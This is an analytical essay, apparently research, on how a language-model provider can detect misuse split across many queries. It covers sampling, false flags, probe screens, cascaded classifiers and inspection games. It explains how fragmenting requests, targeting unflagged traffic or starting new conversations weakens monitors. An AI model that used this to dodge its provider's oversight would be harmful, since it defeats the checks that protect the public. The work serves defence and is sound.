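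### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off, because a state can take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. The IAEA calls it a gross defect when all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect when some fraction remains, and a bias defect when only a small fraction is missing. Small removals are harder to tell from measurement error, so the probability of identifying a falsified item falls as the state spreads the removal across more items.

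Inspectors can calculate this fall from the precision of their instruments. Suppose a state needs the content of three full containers, and the inspectors' instrument has a standard error of 10% of a container's declared content. They raise an alarm whenever a container measures more than 30% short. If the state empties three containers, they will recognise all three. If it takes 30% from each of ten, they will recognise five on average. If it takes 10% from each of thirty, they will recognise 2.3% of them, or 0.7 on average. As in the invented table above, *n* × *r*(*n*) rises at first and then falls. With a standard error of 2% and an alarm at 6%, the inspectors would recognise about 29 of the thirty.

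A state that takes little from each container has to falsify many of them, so a more precise instrument needs to check only a few. Lu and colleagues base their method on this, using increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples. Each instrument misses removals smaller than about one standard error of its measurements, so the next, more precise one has to detect them.

*Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pond with 2,500 spent-fuel assemblies, each holding 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a state could take every pin from 4 assemblies, 28 pins from each of 14, or 2 pins from each of 192. The inspectors check 100 assemblies: 10 with a viewing device that can only tell whether an item is irradiated fuel, 65 with a digital version that can also find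 partial defects, and 25 with a scanner that can find a single missing pin.

If the state empties 4 assemblies, any of the instruments will detect an empty one, but the 100 checks have only a 15% chance of including one of the four. If it takes 2 pins from each of 192 assemblies, the 25 scans alone have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The scans' chance of detecting a defect is at most 87%, because the scanner can miss one. Safeguards analysts calculate the detection probability for everything from a few gross defects to many bias defects, and report the lowest value. A provider could likewise calculate *D* over a range of *n* and report the lowest value instead of the one for a typical campaign.

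A provider could make reviews more precise by using a stronger model or a specialist and allowing more time for each one. If such a review costs five times as much, the provider can afford only a fifth as many, so recall has to rise more than fivefold for the switch to improve detection. Suppose a slow review raised recall for the campaign of 100 fragments from 0.01 to 0.1. Switching the whole budget from a 10% sample of quick reviews to a 2% sample of slow ones would then raise *D* from 9.5% to 18.1%. For a single open request, quick reviews already have a recall of 0.9, and slow ones could raise it to 1 at most, far less than the fivefold increase needed. Since the provider doesn't know which kind of misuse it faces, it has reason to pay for some of each.

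The comparison with safeguards is limited because a reviewer's judgement has no known standard error. Even with physical instruments, *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) found "significant complexity in the effectiveness of partial defect measurements" when it tested the usual assumption that all falsified items have the same amount missing. Fragments of a campaign surely vary more than fuel assemblies do. Inspectors can also add up the small differences they measure across many items, which detects bias defects better than testing each item separately, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. Reviewers could likewise judge several fragments together, but only if the provider can tell which queries belong to the same campaign.

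### False positives add up

The formula for *D* works equally well for mistakes. If reviewers wrongly flag a share *f* of the benign queries they read, a benign user who sends *q* queries receives at least one flag with probability

*F* = 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*q*

Even a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce false flags, mainly for the heaviest users, such as programmers whose agents send requests all day. At a 10% sampling rate, each benign query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely flagged. A user's chance of at least one false flag is therefore 1.0% after 100 queries, 9.5% after 1,000, and 63% after 10,000.

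A benign user with 1,000 queries is therefore as likely to be flagged as the campaign of 100 fragments in the table above. If reviewers read every query, they would on average wrongly flag one of the user's 1,000 queries and recognise one of the campaign's 100 fragments.

The IAEA sets the false alarm probability before it runs a test, generally at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. Its inspectors check far fewer items than a language-model provider does, and they can usually settle a doubtful case by measuring the container again, but a reviewer can't establish what a query's author intended by rereading the query.

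### How much a flag means

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged user is an attacker. If a share *p* of all users are attackers, it is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker who splits a campaign into 20 fragments. At a 10% sampling rate, the provider detects this campaign 18.2% of the time, as the table shows. If every benign user sends 1,000 queries, the provider also flags about 9,500 benign users, so the probability that a given flagged user is the attacker is about 1 in 52,000. Even if the provider always caught the attacker, only about one flagged user in 9,500 would be the attacker.

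A flag multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by *D*/*F*, which is 1.9 here. Those odds start very small, so they are still small after a flag. For the campaign of 100 fragments, *D* and *F* are equal, so a flag doesn't change the odds.

Reviewing more queries doesn't make flags more reliable. At low rates, *D* is about *s* × *n* × *r* and *F* is about *s* × *q* × *f*, so the sampling rate cancels out of their ratio. A provider that doubles its sample catches nearly twice as many attackers but also flags nearly twice as many benign users, so the share of flagged users who are attackers stays about the same. To increase that share, the provider has to raise recall or lower the false-positive rate. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, the false-positive rate in this example would have to be about one in 55 million, which no single review is likely to achieve.

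The provider could instead wait for two flags before acting on an account. This would reduce the share of benign users affected from 9.5% to about 0.5% and raise the odds multiplier from 1.9 to 3.6. But detection of the 20-fragment campaign would fall from 18.2% to 1.7%, because the sample would contain so few fragments that reviewers would rarely recognise two.

A single flag is better used as a reason to look more closely. Safeguards plans include a follow-up sample when inspectors find a defect, and a provider could likewise read more of a flagged user's queries before deciding anything. In the example, reviewing 50 more queries from each of the 9,500 flagged users would take about 476,000 reviews, adding less than 5% to the ten million that produced the flags. If the closer look cleared 99% of the benign users, about 95 would remain under suspicion. It might clear fewer, because whatever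 made a harmless query look suspicious to one reviewer may well mislead the next, especially if both are copies of the same model.

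## A cheap screen before expensive review

When a provider reviews queries at random, almost all of them come from people who mean no harm. An automatic screen scores every query, so the provider can review the most suspicious ones instead. The improvement is very large in theory, but in practice it depends on whether the screen misses fragments from all campaigns equally or mostly from certain kinds of campaign.

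### Catch rates with two stages

Suppose the screen flags a share *f* of all traffic, and reviewers can read a share *b*, which is 1% in the running example. A fragment gets a flag with probability *c*, the screen recall. If *f* is no larger than *b*, reviewers read every flagged query. If *f* is larger, the provider picks flagged queries at random, and each has a chance of *b*/*f* of going to review. The reviewer then recognises the fragment with probability *r*. The chance that a given fragment exposes the campaign, its catch rate, is therefore

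*c* × min(1, *b*/*f*) × *r*

where min(1, *b*/*f*) is the smaller of the two numbers. The detection probability follows as before:

*D* = 1 − (1 − *c* × min(1, *b*/*f*) × *r*)ⁿ

Under uniform sampling, the catch rate is *b* × *r*. When the screen flags more queries than reviewers can read, screening multiplies that rate by *c*/*f*, the lift. If a screen flags 80% of fragments (*c*) but only 5% of traffic (*f*), a flagged query is 16 times as likely to be a fragment as a query drawn from all traffic, so reviewing one flagged query catches as many fragments on average as reviewing 16 random ones. When the screen flags fewer queries than reviewers can read, the gain is only *c*/*b*, because reviewers run out of flagged queries.

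The recalls in this table are invented, but they follow a typical pattern in which a stricter screen misses more fragments and flags a richer selection of traffic:

| Share of traffic flagged | Screen recall | Lift | Catch rate per fragment | *D* for 20 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, uniform sampling | | 1 | 0.005 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 16 | 0.08 | 81% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 30 | 0.15 | 96% |
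| 1% | 0.4 | 40 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 50 | 0.125 | 93% |

With the same 10,000 reviews a day, the probability of detection rises from 9.5% to 99%. The provider would have to review 40% of its traffic to match that by uniform sampling.

### Where to set the threshold

The screen in the 1% row performs best even though it misses 60% of fragments. A looser screen catches more fragments but also flags so many benign queries that reviewers can't read everything it flags.

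This holds for any screen with a concave receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. Because fragments are rare, the false-positive rate almost equals the share of traffic flagged, so the curve shows how *c* grows with *f*. On a concave curve, each additional slice of traffic adds no more fragments than the previous slice of the same size. In the table, the most suspicious 1% of traffic contains 40% of the fragments, the next 1% contains 20%, and the next 3% contains another 20%.

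On such a curve, the lift never rises as the screen flags more, because the added traffic never has a higher share of misuse than the traffic already flagged. If *f* is above *b*, the catch rate is *b* × *r* times the lift, so flagging less raises it or leaves it unchanged. If *f* is below *b*, the catch rate is *c* × *r*, and flagging more raises it. The best threshold therefore flags exactly as much as reviewers can read. The provider could meet that target by ranking the day's queries by score and reviewing the top 10,000, but only once the day is over. A provider that wants quicker verdicts has to set a threshold in advance and accept that the number of flags will vary.

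A real curve may not be concave for fragments. A screen trained on openly harmful requests may give its highest scores to novelists' questions about poisons and students' questions about famous hacks, and somewhat lower scores to fragments. Suppose the top 1% of traffic contains only 10% of the fragments, while the top 3% contains 60%. Reviewing the top 1% gives a detection probability of 64%. Reviewing a random third of the top 3% takes the same number of reviews and gives 88%. Random selection among flagged queries helps where the curve is not concave, because mixing two thresholds at random can reach any point on the straight line between them. Kramár and colleagues use the same method to interpolate between the settings of a two-stage classifier, and show that the setting with the lowest error needs no randomisation.

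### A more realistic lift

A lift of 40 is modest for openly harmful requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 91% of short prompts asking for help with cyberattacks and 0.7% of ordinary programming prompts, a lift of about 130.

Fragments are harder to screen. In the benchmark that Brown and colleagues published in 2025, Llama Guard reached an AUC of 0.76 on split queries after fine-tuning. If its scores for safe and unsafe queries formed two bell curves of equal width, it would flag about 9% of fragments when set to flag 1% of traffic. That is a lift of 9, which would raise the detection probability in the running example to 61%. Before fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.60, which gives a lift of 2.5 and a detection probability of 22% under the same assumption. These estimates may be too low, since ordinary traffic should be easier to tell from fragments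 than the benchmark's safe queries are. Even without fine-tuning, the screen would more than double the detection probability, provided its misses were independent.

### What a screen does to false flags

A screen changes which queries reviewers read but not how many. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the benign queries they read, they produce about ten false flags a day with or without the screen. Since the screen raises detection about tenfold, from 9.5% to 99%, a flag on a user becomes about ten times stronger as evidence of misuse.

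*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, shows that if two checks make independent errors and only items flagged by both count, their recalls multiply and so do their false-positive rates. The strength of the evidence, recall divided by false-positive rate, therefore multiplies too. The paper then considers a second check that copies the first one's mistakes a share *ρ* of the time. The second check adds less as *ρ* grows, and nothing when *ρ* reaches 1. The paper warns that two prompts run on the same underlying model act as a single detector that takes longer to run.

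Screens and reviewers probably raise some of the same false alarms, since a harmless query that triggers the screen may well look suspicious to a reviewer too. If reviewers wrongly flagged 4% of the benign queries the screen sent them, instead of 0.1%, a single flagged query would be no stronger evidence of misuse than under uniform sampling.

The false alarms also concentrate on the same people. The probe that flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming prompts flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about it. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) found a similar concentration in web traffic. Among the 21 servers with enough harmless requests to compare, 11 had none flagged, but one had 88% flagged because a program kept sending it a stray pair of brackets. A security professional whose work resembles misuse could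 likewise be flagged for review every day.

### When misses belong to the same campaign

The detection probabilities above are calculated as if each fragment had the same chance of being flagged, regardless of whether the others were flagged. But the fragments of a campaign share a subject, a style and often an author, so a screen that has never encountered that kind of misuse will probably miss most of them.

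Suppose half of all campaigns are invisible to the screen, and the screen flags 80% of the fragments of the other half while flagging 1% of traffic. Average recall is 0.4, the same as in the best row of the table. Detection is very different:

| Fragments (*n*) | *D* if recall is 0.4 for every campaign | *D* if half of campaigns are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.2% |
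| 7 | 79.0% | 48.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 50.0% |

Review almost always catches a 20-fragment campaign in the visible half but never catches one in the invisible half, so *D* cannot rise above 50%, however many fragments there are. A larger review budget doesn't raise this limit if it all goes to flagged traffic. Uniform sampling would catch 9.5% of the invisible campaigns, which is a reason to keep reviewing some unflagged traffic.

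Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how often a screen misses a new kind of attack. In the systems they studied, a fast model clears most web requests as harmless and forwards the rest to a slower, more careful check. To imitate a new kind of attack, they removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and from everything used to set thresholds. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folders that a website makes public. The simplest screen, which works from short sequences of characters, was allowed to forward 5% of harmless traffic. It forwarded 97.3% of path-traversal requests when it had trained on that family and 2.1% when it had not.

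In the running example, with 5% of traffic flagged and a fifth of it reviewed, those recalls would give detection probabilities of 87% and 4%. In the unfamiliar case the lift is below one, so reviewing flagged traffic would be worse than choosing queries at random. The gap was smaller for ModernBERT, a more capable language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a detector. But when it had not been trained on the path-traversal family, the share of those requests it flagged varied from 50% to 81% across ten training runs. Every run flagged at least 98.4% of familiar attacks, so testing on known attacks would not have shown which runs did poorly on the unfamiliar family.

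Moving the threshold may not fix this. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to spot unsafe requests about photographs and then tested them on a different benchmark. Average recall was between 6% and 14% when the threshold was reset to flag 5% of the new benign requests, whereas probes trained on the new benchmark reached at least 34%. The lift was between 1.3 and 2.9. The transferred probes no longer reliably ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

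### Why variation lowers detection

The half-invisible case is an extreme example of a general rule. Let *x* be the catch rate per fragment for a particular campaign, and let it vary between campaigns around an average *x̄*. A campaign's detection probability is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Plotted against *x*, this curve rises steeply and then flattens. For 20 fragments, raising *x* from 0 to 0.1 adds 88 percentage points, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 11. A provider therefore loses more on campaigns that are harder than average to catch than it gains on those that are easier. By Jensen's inequality, which applies to any curve that bends downward,

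average *D* ≤ 1 − (1 − *x̄*)ⁿ

The two sides are equal only if every campaign has the same catch rate or consists of a single fragment. With two fragments, the shortfall equals the variance of *x*. If half of the campaigns have a catch rate of 0 and the other half have 0.4, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so *D* is 36% − 4% = 32%.

A common way to model less extreme variation is to draw each campaign's catch rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The number of fragments caught in a campaign then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the average detection probability is

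*D* = 1 − [*β*/(*α* + *β*)] × [(*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1)] × … × [(*β* + *n* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *n* − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next fragment escapes, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards one, because a campaign that has already escaped many times is probably one that the screen handles badly. The average catch rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the correlation between the outcomes for two fragments of the same campaign is 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). With the average held at 0.2, as in the best row of the earlier table:

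| Correlation between fragments | *D* for 20 fragments | *D* for 100 fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.9% | 93.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.0% | 65.8% |

Without correlation, each extra fragment cuts the chance of a miss by a fifth. In the beta-binomial model, the chance of a miss in a long campaign falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −*α*. At a correlation of 0.5, *α* is 0.2, and doubling the length of a campaign cuts the chance of a miss by only about 13%.

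The correlation alone doesn't determine *D*. In the half-invisible case, the correlation is 0.25 and *D* for 20 fragments is 50%. A beta distribution with the same average and correlation gives 75%, because it assigns most of the hard campaigns a small catch rate instead of zero. A provider most needs to know how many campaigns its screen cannot catch at all. That is difficult to estimate, because undetected campaigns leave no labelled examples.

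### What four cascades cost and how much they pass on

A cascade is a series of checks, each more expensive than the one before. In the four studies compared here, a model does the most expensive check, so it can examine a much larger share of traffic than human reviewers could.

| Study | Screen | Second check | Share passed on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Probe | Classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% of real traffic | About 1/40 of an earlier single classifier |
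| Kramár and colleagues | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | About 1/50 of using Flash throughout |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) | Probe, or one retrained layer of the main model | Classifier based on the full-size model | Varied | Less than 1/10 of the full-size classifier |
| Kisielewicz and colleagues | Character sequences, ModernBERT or fixed rules | Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability | 20% | One-fifth as many calls to Jev |

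Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as the cost of the screen plus *f* times the cost of the second check, where *f* is the fraction of traffic that reaches the second check. For a probe, they use an illustrative cost of about 0.1% of the main model's, because the true figure is confidential. If a probe screened all traffic and the second check cost as much as the main model and examined 5% of traffic, the cascade would cost 5.1% as much as running the second check on everything.

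The screen can become the main expense because it runs on every query. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first used a language model about a third the size of the second classifier as the screen. It passed roughly 10% of traffic to the second classifier and accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's cost by a factor of about eight. By contrast, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a cascade for security logs that uses simple detectors to reduce 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals. The system combines related signals into 85 alerts and sends only those to a language model, at a cost of less than one cent each.

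If a provider receives a million queries a day and the first check passes on 5.5% of them, the second check would receive 55,000. That is far more than the 10,000 reviews in the running example. But in the deployment trial of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the complete system refused only 0.05% of queries, which would be 500 a day, few enough for people to read them all. Human review would then be a third stage, and the chance that a reviewer sees a fragment would depend on both automatic checks.

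### How much the cascades caught

*Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report what share of harmful exchanges its probe passes on. For the earlier language-model screen, it says only that the threshold passed on the "vast majority" of the company's own attack examples. Its main evidence is that people paid to break the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final cascade, compared with two in 226,000 on a single classifier that checked everything. Those counts are too small to show that the cascade is better, but they don't suggest that the screen made it worse. The design may help against shared misses because the final verdict combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, and these were less closely correlated than the scores of two classifiers built from separate language models.

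Kramár and colleagues instead use their probe to clear queries with very low scores and flag those with very high scores, sending only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean higher recall.

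Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a weak classifier to screen prompts before a full-size one. On several thousand prompts seeking information about biological weapons, this cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some of these cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, because the screen removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They caution that nobody had yet attacked these systems directly, and that the full-size classifier never receives a prompt that the weak one has cleared.

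Kisielewicz and colleagues found that Jev on its own sent 99% of unfamiliar path-traversal requests to the final, slow check. When another screen chose which fifth of the traffic Jev received, the figure fell to 19% with a screen based on character sequences and 79% with ModernBERT. It was 97% with a long-established set of hand-written rules, because the rules did not depend on training examples. But the same rules did badly on recently published attacks, and the cascade sent on only 73% of them, compared with 98% for Jev alone. Many of the missed attacks bypassed a login and looked like normal use of the site. The rules gave 80% of these login bypasses a score of zero, the same score they gave most harmless traffic.

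A weak second check can also miss much of the misuse that a good screen catches, because overall recall is the screen's recall multiplied by the check's. Zhang and colleagues tested cascades that counted a request as unsafe only if both a probe and a separate safety check flagged it. False positives fell to between 0% and 1.1%, but recall with the smaller of their two models fell from 40.3% to 16.9% on one benchmark and from 34.9% to 4.2% on another.

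### Single requests and split tasks

None of the four cascade studies tested misuse spread over separate queries. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested single prompts, and Kisielewicz and colleagues tested single web requests. Some attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* scatter the pieces of a harmful request through one long prompt, but the classifier still receives all the pieces together, whereas in the campaigns considered here each piece arrives in a separate query.

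Kramár and colleagues come closest to testing split misuse, with conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious after several turns. Their selected probe missed 26% of these conversations and 9% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the conversations. Both would probably miss more fragments that never become explicit, since each of these conversations ends with an explicit request.

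A screen could do better if it read each message together with the earlier ones, but this takes more compute. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a language model rereads the whole conversation at every message, the total amount it reads grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 20 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 210 messages, and for 200 messages, 20,100. A probe avoids most of this extra compute because the main model has already processed the earlier messages to answer them. But this only gives the probe context from the current conversation, so if a user starts a new one for each fragment, the probe has no more context than a screen that reads one message at a time.

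## Dividing the review budget by risk

A provider that reviews only flagged queries can't detect a campaign that its screen never flags, but ignoring the flags wastes most of the reviews. The provider can instead review every class of traffic, each at a different rate. How much the rates should differ depends on what the provider knows about campaigns and whether the people behind them can adapt.

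### A sampling rate for each class

In stratified sampling, an inspector divides a population into classes, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. A provider could use two strata, flagged and unflagged traffic, or finer ones based on subject or score. It could also give every query its own sampling rate, as long as the rates add up to the number of reviews it can carry out.

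Suppose a campaign has *n*ₕ fragments in stratum *h*, where the sampling rate is *s*ₕ and the review recall is *r*ₕ. As before, these fragments all escape with probability (1 − *s*ₕ*r*ₕ)^(*n*ₕ). The campaign goes undetected only if its fragments escape in every stratum. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply:

*D* = 1 − ∏ₕ (1 − *s*ₕ*r*ₕ)^(*n*ₕ)

where ∏ₕ means the product over all strata. If each query has its own rate, the product has one factor for each fragment.

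The formula also shows where a review does the most good. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ queries and the provider reviews *m*ₕ of them, the sampling rate is *m*ₕ/*N*ₕ. At low rates, *D* depends only on the expected number of recognised fragments, which is the sum of *m*ₕ × *n*ₕ*r*ₕ/*N*ₕ over the strata. Each review in stratum *h* therefore adds *n*ₕ*r*ₕ/*N*ₕ to the expected number, which is the stratum's number of recognisable fragments per query. If the campaign doesn't move its fragments in response to the provider's choices, the budget should go first to the stratum where this number is highest. At high rates, however, a stratum small enough to read in full can be a better choice than one with slightly more recognisable fragments per query that the provider can only sample, because perfect reviewers who read a whole stratum will find every recognisable fragment in it.

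In the running example, suppose the screen flags 20,000 of the day's million queries, and these contain 12 of the campaign's 20 fragments. With a recall of 0.5, reviewers recognise on average one fragment per 3,333 reviews of flagged queries and one per 245,000 reviews of unflagged queries, so a review of a flagged query is about 73 times as likely to identify a fragment.

If all 10,000 reviews go to flagged traffic, reviewers read half of it, and each flagged fragment exposes the campaign with probability 0.25. All 12 escape with probability 0.75¹², or 3.2%, so *D* is 96.8%. Uniform sampling gives 9.5%. (The 96.8% is slightly higher than the 96% in the earlier table for a screen with the same recall, because there the number of flagged fragments varied between campaigns.)

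### The purpose and price of a random floor

If the screen flags none of the 20 fragments, the 96.8% detection probability falls to zero. The usual remedy is a random floor, a minimum sampling rate for all traffic. The table shows the effect of moving reviews from flagged to unflagged traffic.

| Share of reviews spent on unflagged traffic | *D*, 12 of 20 fragments flagged | *D*, none of 20 flagged | *D*, none of 1,000 flagged |
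|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 80.3% | 5.0% | 92.2% |
| 98% (uniform sampling) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 99.3% |

An 80/20 split lowers detection of the partly flagged campaign by 3.6 percentage points and raises detection of the hidden one from zero to 2.0%. If every campaign had this length and followed one of these two patterns, the split would raise the average detection probability only if more than 64% of campaigns were hidden. The floor is much more likely to detect long campaigns. If the hidden ones had 1,000 fragments, the split would raise the average once they made up about 5% of all campaigns.

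A floor also gives the provider information that it can't get from flagged traffic. Any fragment that reviewers find in unflagged traffic is one the screen missed, and the provider can use it to retrain the screen. Because the provider knows the sampling rate, it can also weight the results to estimate what the rest of the unflagged traffic contains. For this purpose, even the 5% floor, which lowers detection probability by less than one percentage point, is far better than no floor.

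### Rates that follow the square root of risk

These calculations assume that the provider knows where the fragments are. Usually it has only an estimate of risk, and it has to decide how closely its sampling rates should follow that estimate. Press (2009) found that giving someone with ten times the risk ten times the reviews can be no better than ignoring risk altogether. That paper, *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, examined airport screening and police investigations.

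His model has a population of *N* people, exactly one of whom is the target. Person *i* is the target with probability *p*ᵢ, and the inspector knows these probabilities. Each draw selects person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, whatever happened in earlier draws. If person *i* is the target, the inspector needs an average of 1/*q*ᵢ draws to select them, so the average over all possible targets is

expected draws = Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

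Under uniform sampling, every *q*ᵢ is 1/*N*, and the sum is *N*. When sampling is proportional to risk, *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, so each of the *N* terms is 1 and the sum is again *N*. Moving a little sampling probability from person *j* to person *i* shortens the search if *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ² is larger than *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ². The expected number of draws is therefore lowest when these ratios are equal for everyone, which makes *q*ᵢ proportional to √*p*ᵢ. That minimum is (Σ √*p*ᵢ)².

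If 100 of 10,000 people carry half the total risk, each of them is 99 times as likely to be the target as each of the other 9,900.

| Sampling rates | Average draws if the target is one of the 100 | Average draws if the target is one of the 9,900 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to risk | 200 | 19,800 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to square root of risk | 1,095 | 10,895 | 5,995 |

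Proportional sampling quickly finds a target among the 100 high-risk people. If the target is one of the low-risk people, the inspector spends half of all draws on the 100 high-risk people, who are innocent, and checks each of them about 99 times, on average, before finding the target. Square-root sampling avoids most of this repetition because it checks a high-risk person only about ten times as often as a low-risk person, instead of 99 times as often.

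Press also considers an inspector who sometimes fails to recognise the target. The best rates are then proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the chance of recognising person *i* as the target, so lower recall means a higher sampling rate. Press compares the opposite policy, searching mainly where recognition is easy, to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. If recall for the 9,900 were a quarter of that for the 100, the best sampling rate for the 100 would be five times that for the 9,900, instead of ten times.

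### Which assumptions hold for queries

The square-root rule depends on drawing without memory. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, separate this assumption from others that Press left implicit. Their 16 models differ in whether the inspector can rank the items by risk, always recognises the target, may draw the same item again, and remembers earlier results. The square-root rule is optimal when the inspector cannot rank the items or remember earlier results, and may draw the same item again.

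An inspector who can order the items and always recognises the target should start with the highest risk and work down the list. In the example, this takes about 2,550 checks on average, less than half as many as square-root sampling. A provider can do this with a day's stored queries, since it has no reason to reread a query that a perfect reviewer has cleared. If reviewers make mistakes, a second look may be worthwhile. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the inspector should always choose the item most likely to expose the target on the next check. With a recall of 0.5, a query that one reviewer has cleared has the same priority as a new query with half its original risk, provided the two reviews are independent.

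Press's assumption fits accounts better than queries. A security professional whose work the screen flags every morning is like an innocent traveller whom airport staff keep stopping. The provider could record that reviewers have cleared the account and review it less often. But the account's owner may begin a campaign later, or someone else may take the account over, so a clearance should eventually expire. Hoogstrate and Klaassen add that people who pass a checkpoint often, such as frequent flyers, should be less likely to be inspected each time. If two accounts pose equal risk but one sends 1,000 queries a day and the other sends ten, the busier account's rate per query would be a hundredth of the other's. This makes sense for finding a guilty person, who is equally guilty on every visit, but a campaign's fragments may be only a few of an account's queries.

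The models also assume the inspector knows the risks exactly. A screen's score isn't a probability, and it is least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of misuse. Errors in the risks, false positives and an unknown number of targets are all normal in query traffic, but Hoogstrate and Klaassen leave them to later work.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, makes a more basic objection. Minimising the expected number of draws makes sense if the search can continue until it succeeds, but airport staff have to stop an attacker before the flight, so they should minimise the chance that the attacker gets through. In Meng's example, staff can check 220 of 880 passengers. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. If staff check the 220 passengers with the highest risk, the attacker escapes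 15% of the time, compared with 33.75% under square-root sampling and 75% under uniform sampling.

Meng also corrects an error in a later article by Press, whose formula could give some groups sampling probabilities above 100%. The solution is to check everyone in those groups and divide the remaining checks among the others. In Meng's example, the square-root rule means checking all of the first group, half of the second and an eighth of the third.

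If the attacker passes through *L* times, and staff choose whom to check independently each time, the chance of escape is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*L*, where *q*ᵢ is now the chance of checking person *i* on each pass. For a single pass, the best policy is to check only the highest-risk people. As *L* grows, the best checking rates become more equal and approach uniform sampling. A campaign of *n* fragments in one stratum is exposed to sampling *n* times, so *L* corresponds to *n*.

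This makes the best division of a review budget depend heavily on campaign length. Suppose half of all campaigns send every fragment through flagged traffic and the other half send none there. With the same 20,000 flagged queries, 10,000 reviews and recall of 0.5, the average detection probabilities are:

| Fragments (*n*) | Uniform | Square root | All reviews on flagged traffic | Best rates | Share of reviews on flagged traffic at the best rates |
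|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 27.8% | 49.8% | 50.5% | 75% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 50.0% | 79.8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 50.0% | 99.6% | 4% |

For campaigns of 20 fragments, most of the budget should go to flagged traffic, though the exact share hardly matters. For campaigns of 200 fragments, the provider can catch almost every visible campaign with fewer than a thousand reviews of flagged traffic, and the other nine thousand reviews are more useful elsewhere. Square-root rates work nearly as well as the best rates for 200-fragment campaigns, but much worse for 20-fragment ones.

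### An opponent who responds to the rates

The discussion so far has assumed that each kind of traffic carries a fixed risk, but someone who knows or guesses that a provider reviews one kind less may move their misuse to it. Inspection games model this problem as one in which an inspector with limited resources chooses where to look and an opponent chooses where to break the rules.

Suppose police can inspect one of two warehouses, and a smuggler hides a package in one of them. An inspection finds the package 90% of the time in the first warehouse, but only 30% of the time in the second, where the layout makes searching harder. If the police always inspect the first warehouse, the smuggler uses the second and is never caught. If they inspect each one half the time, the smuggler still uses the second and is caught 15% of the time. The best plan is to inspect the first 25% of the time and the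 second 75% of the time, which gives a 22.5% chance of detection in either place. Any other split would lower the chance of detection in one warehouse, and the smuggler would use that one.

The same reasoning applies to query traffic. If a fragment is equally useful in every stratum and the opponent can freely choose where to send it, the provider should equalise *s*ₕ*r*ₕ across strata. With equal recall, this means uniform sampling, and *D* for 20 fragments is again 9.5%. The screen doesn't improve detection because the opponent can avoid it without making the fragments less useful. If recall were half as high in unflagged traffic as in flagged traffic, the provider would have to sample unflagged traffic at twice the rate of flagged traffic, and the guaranteed detection probability would fall to 4.9%.

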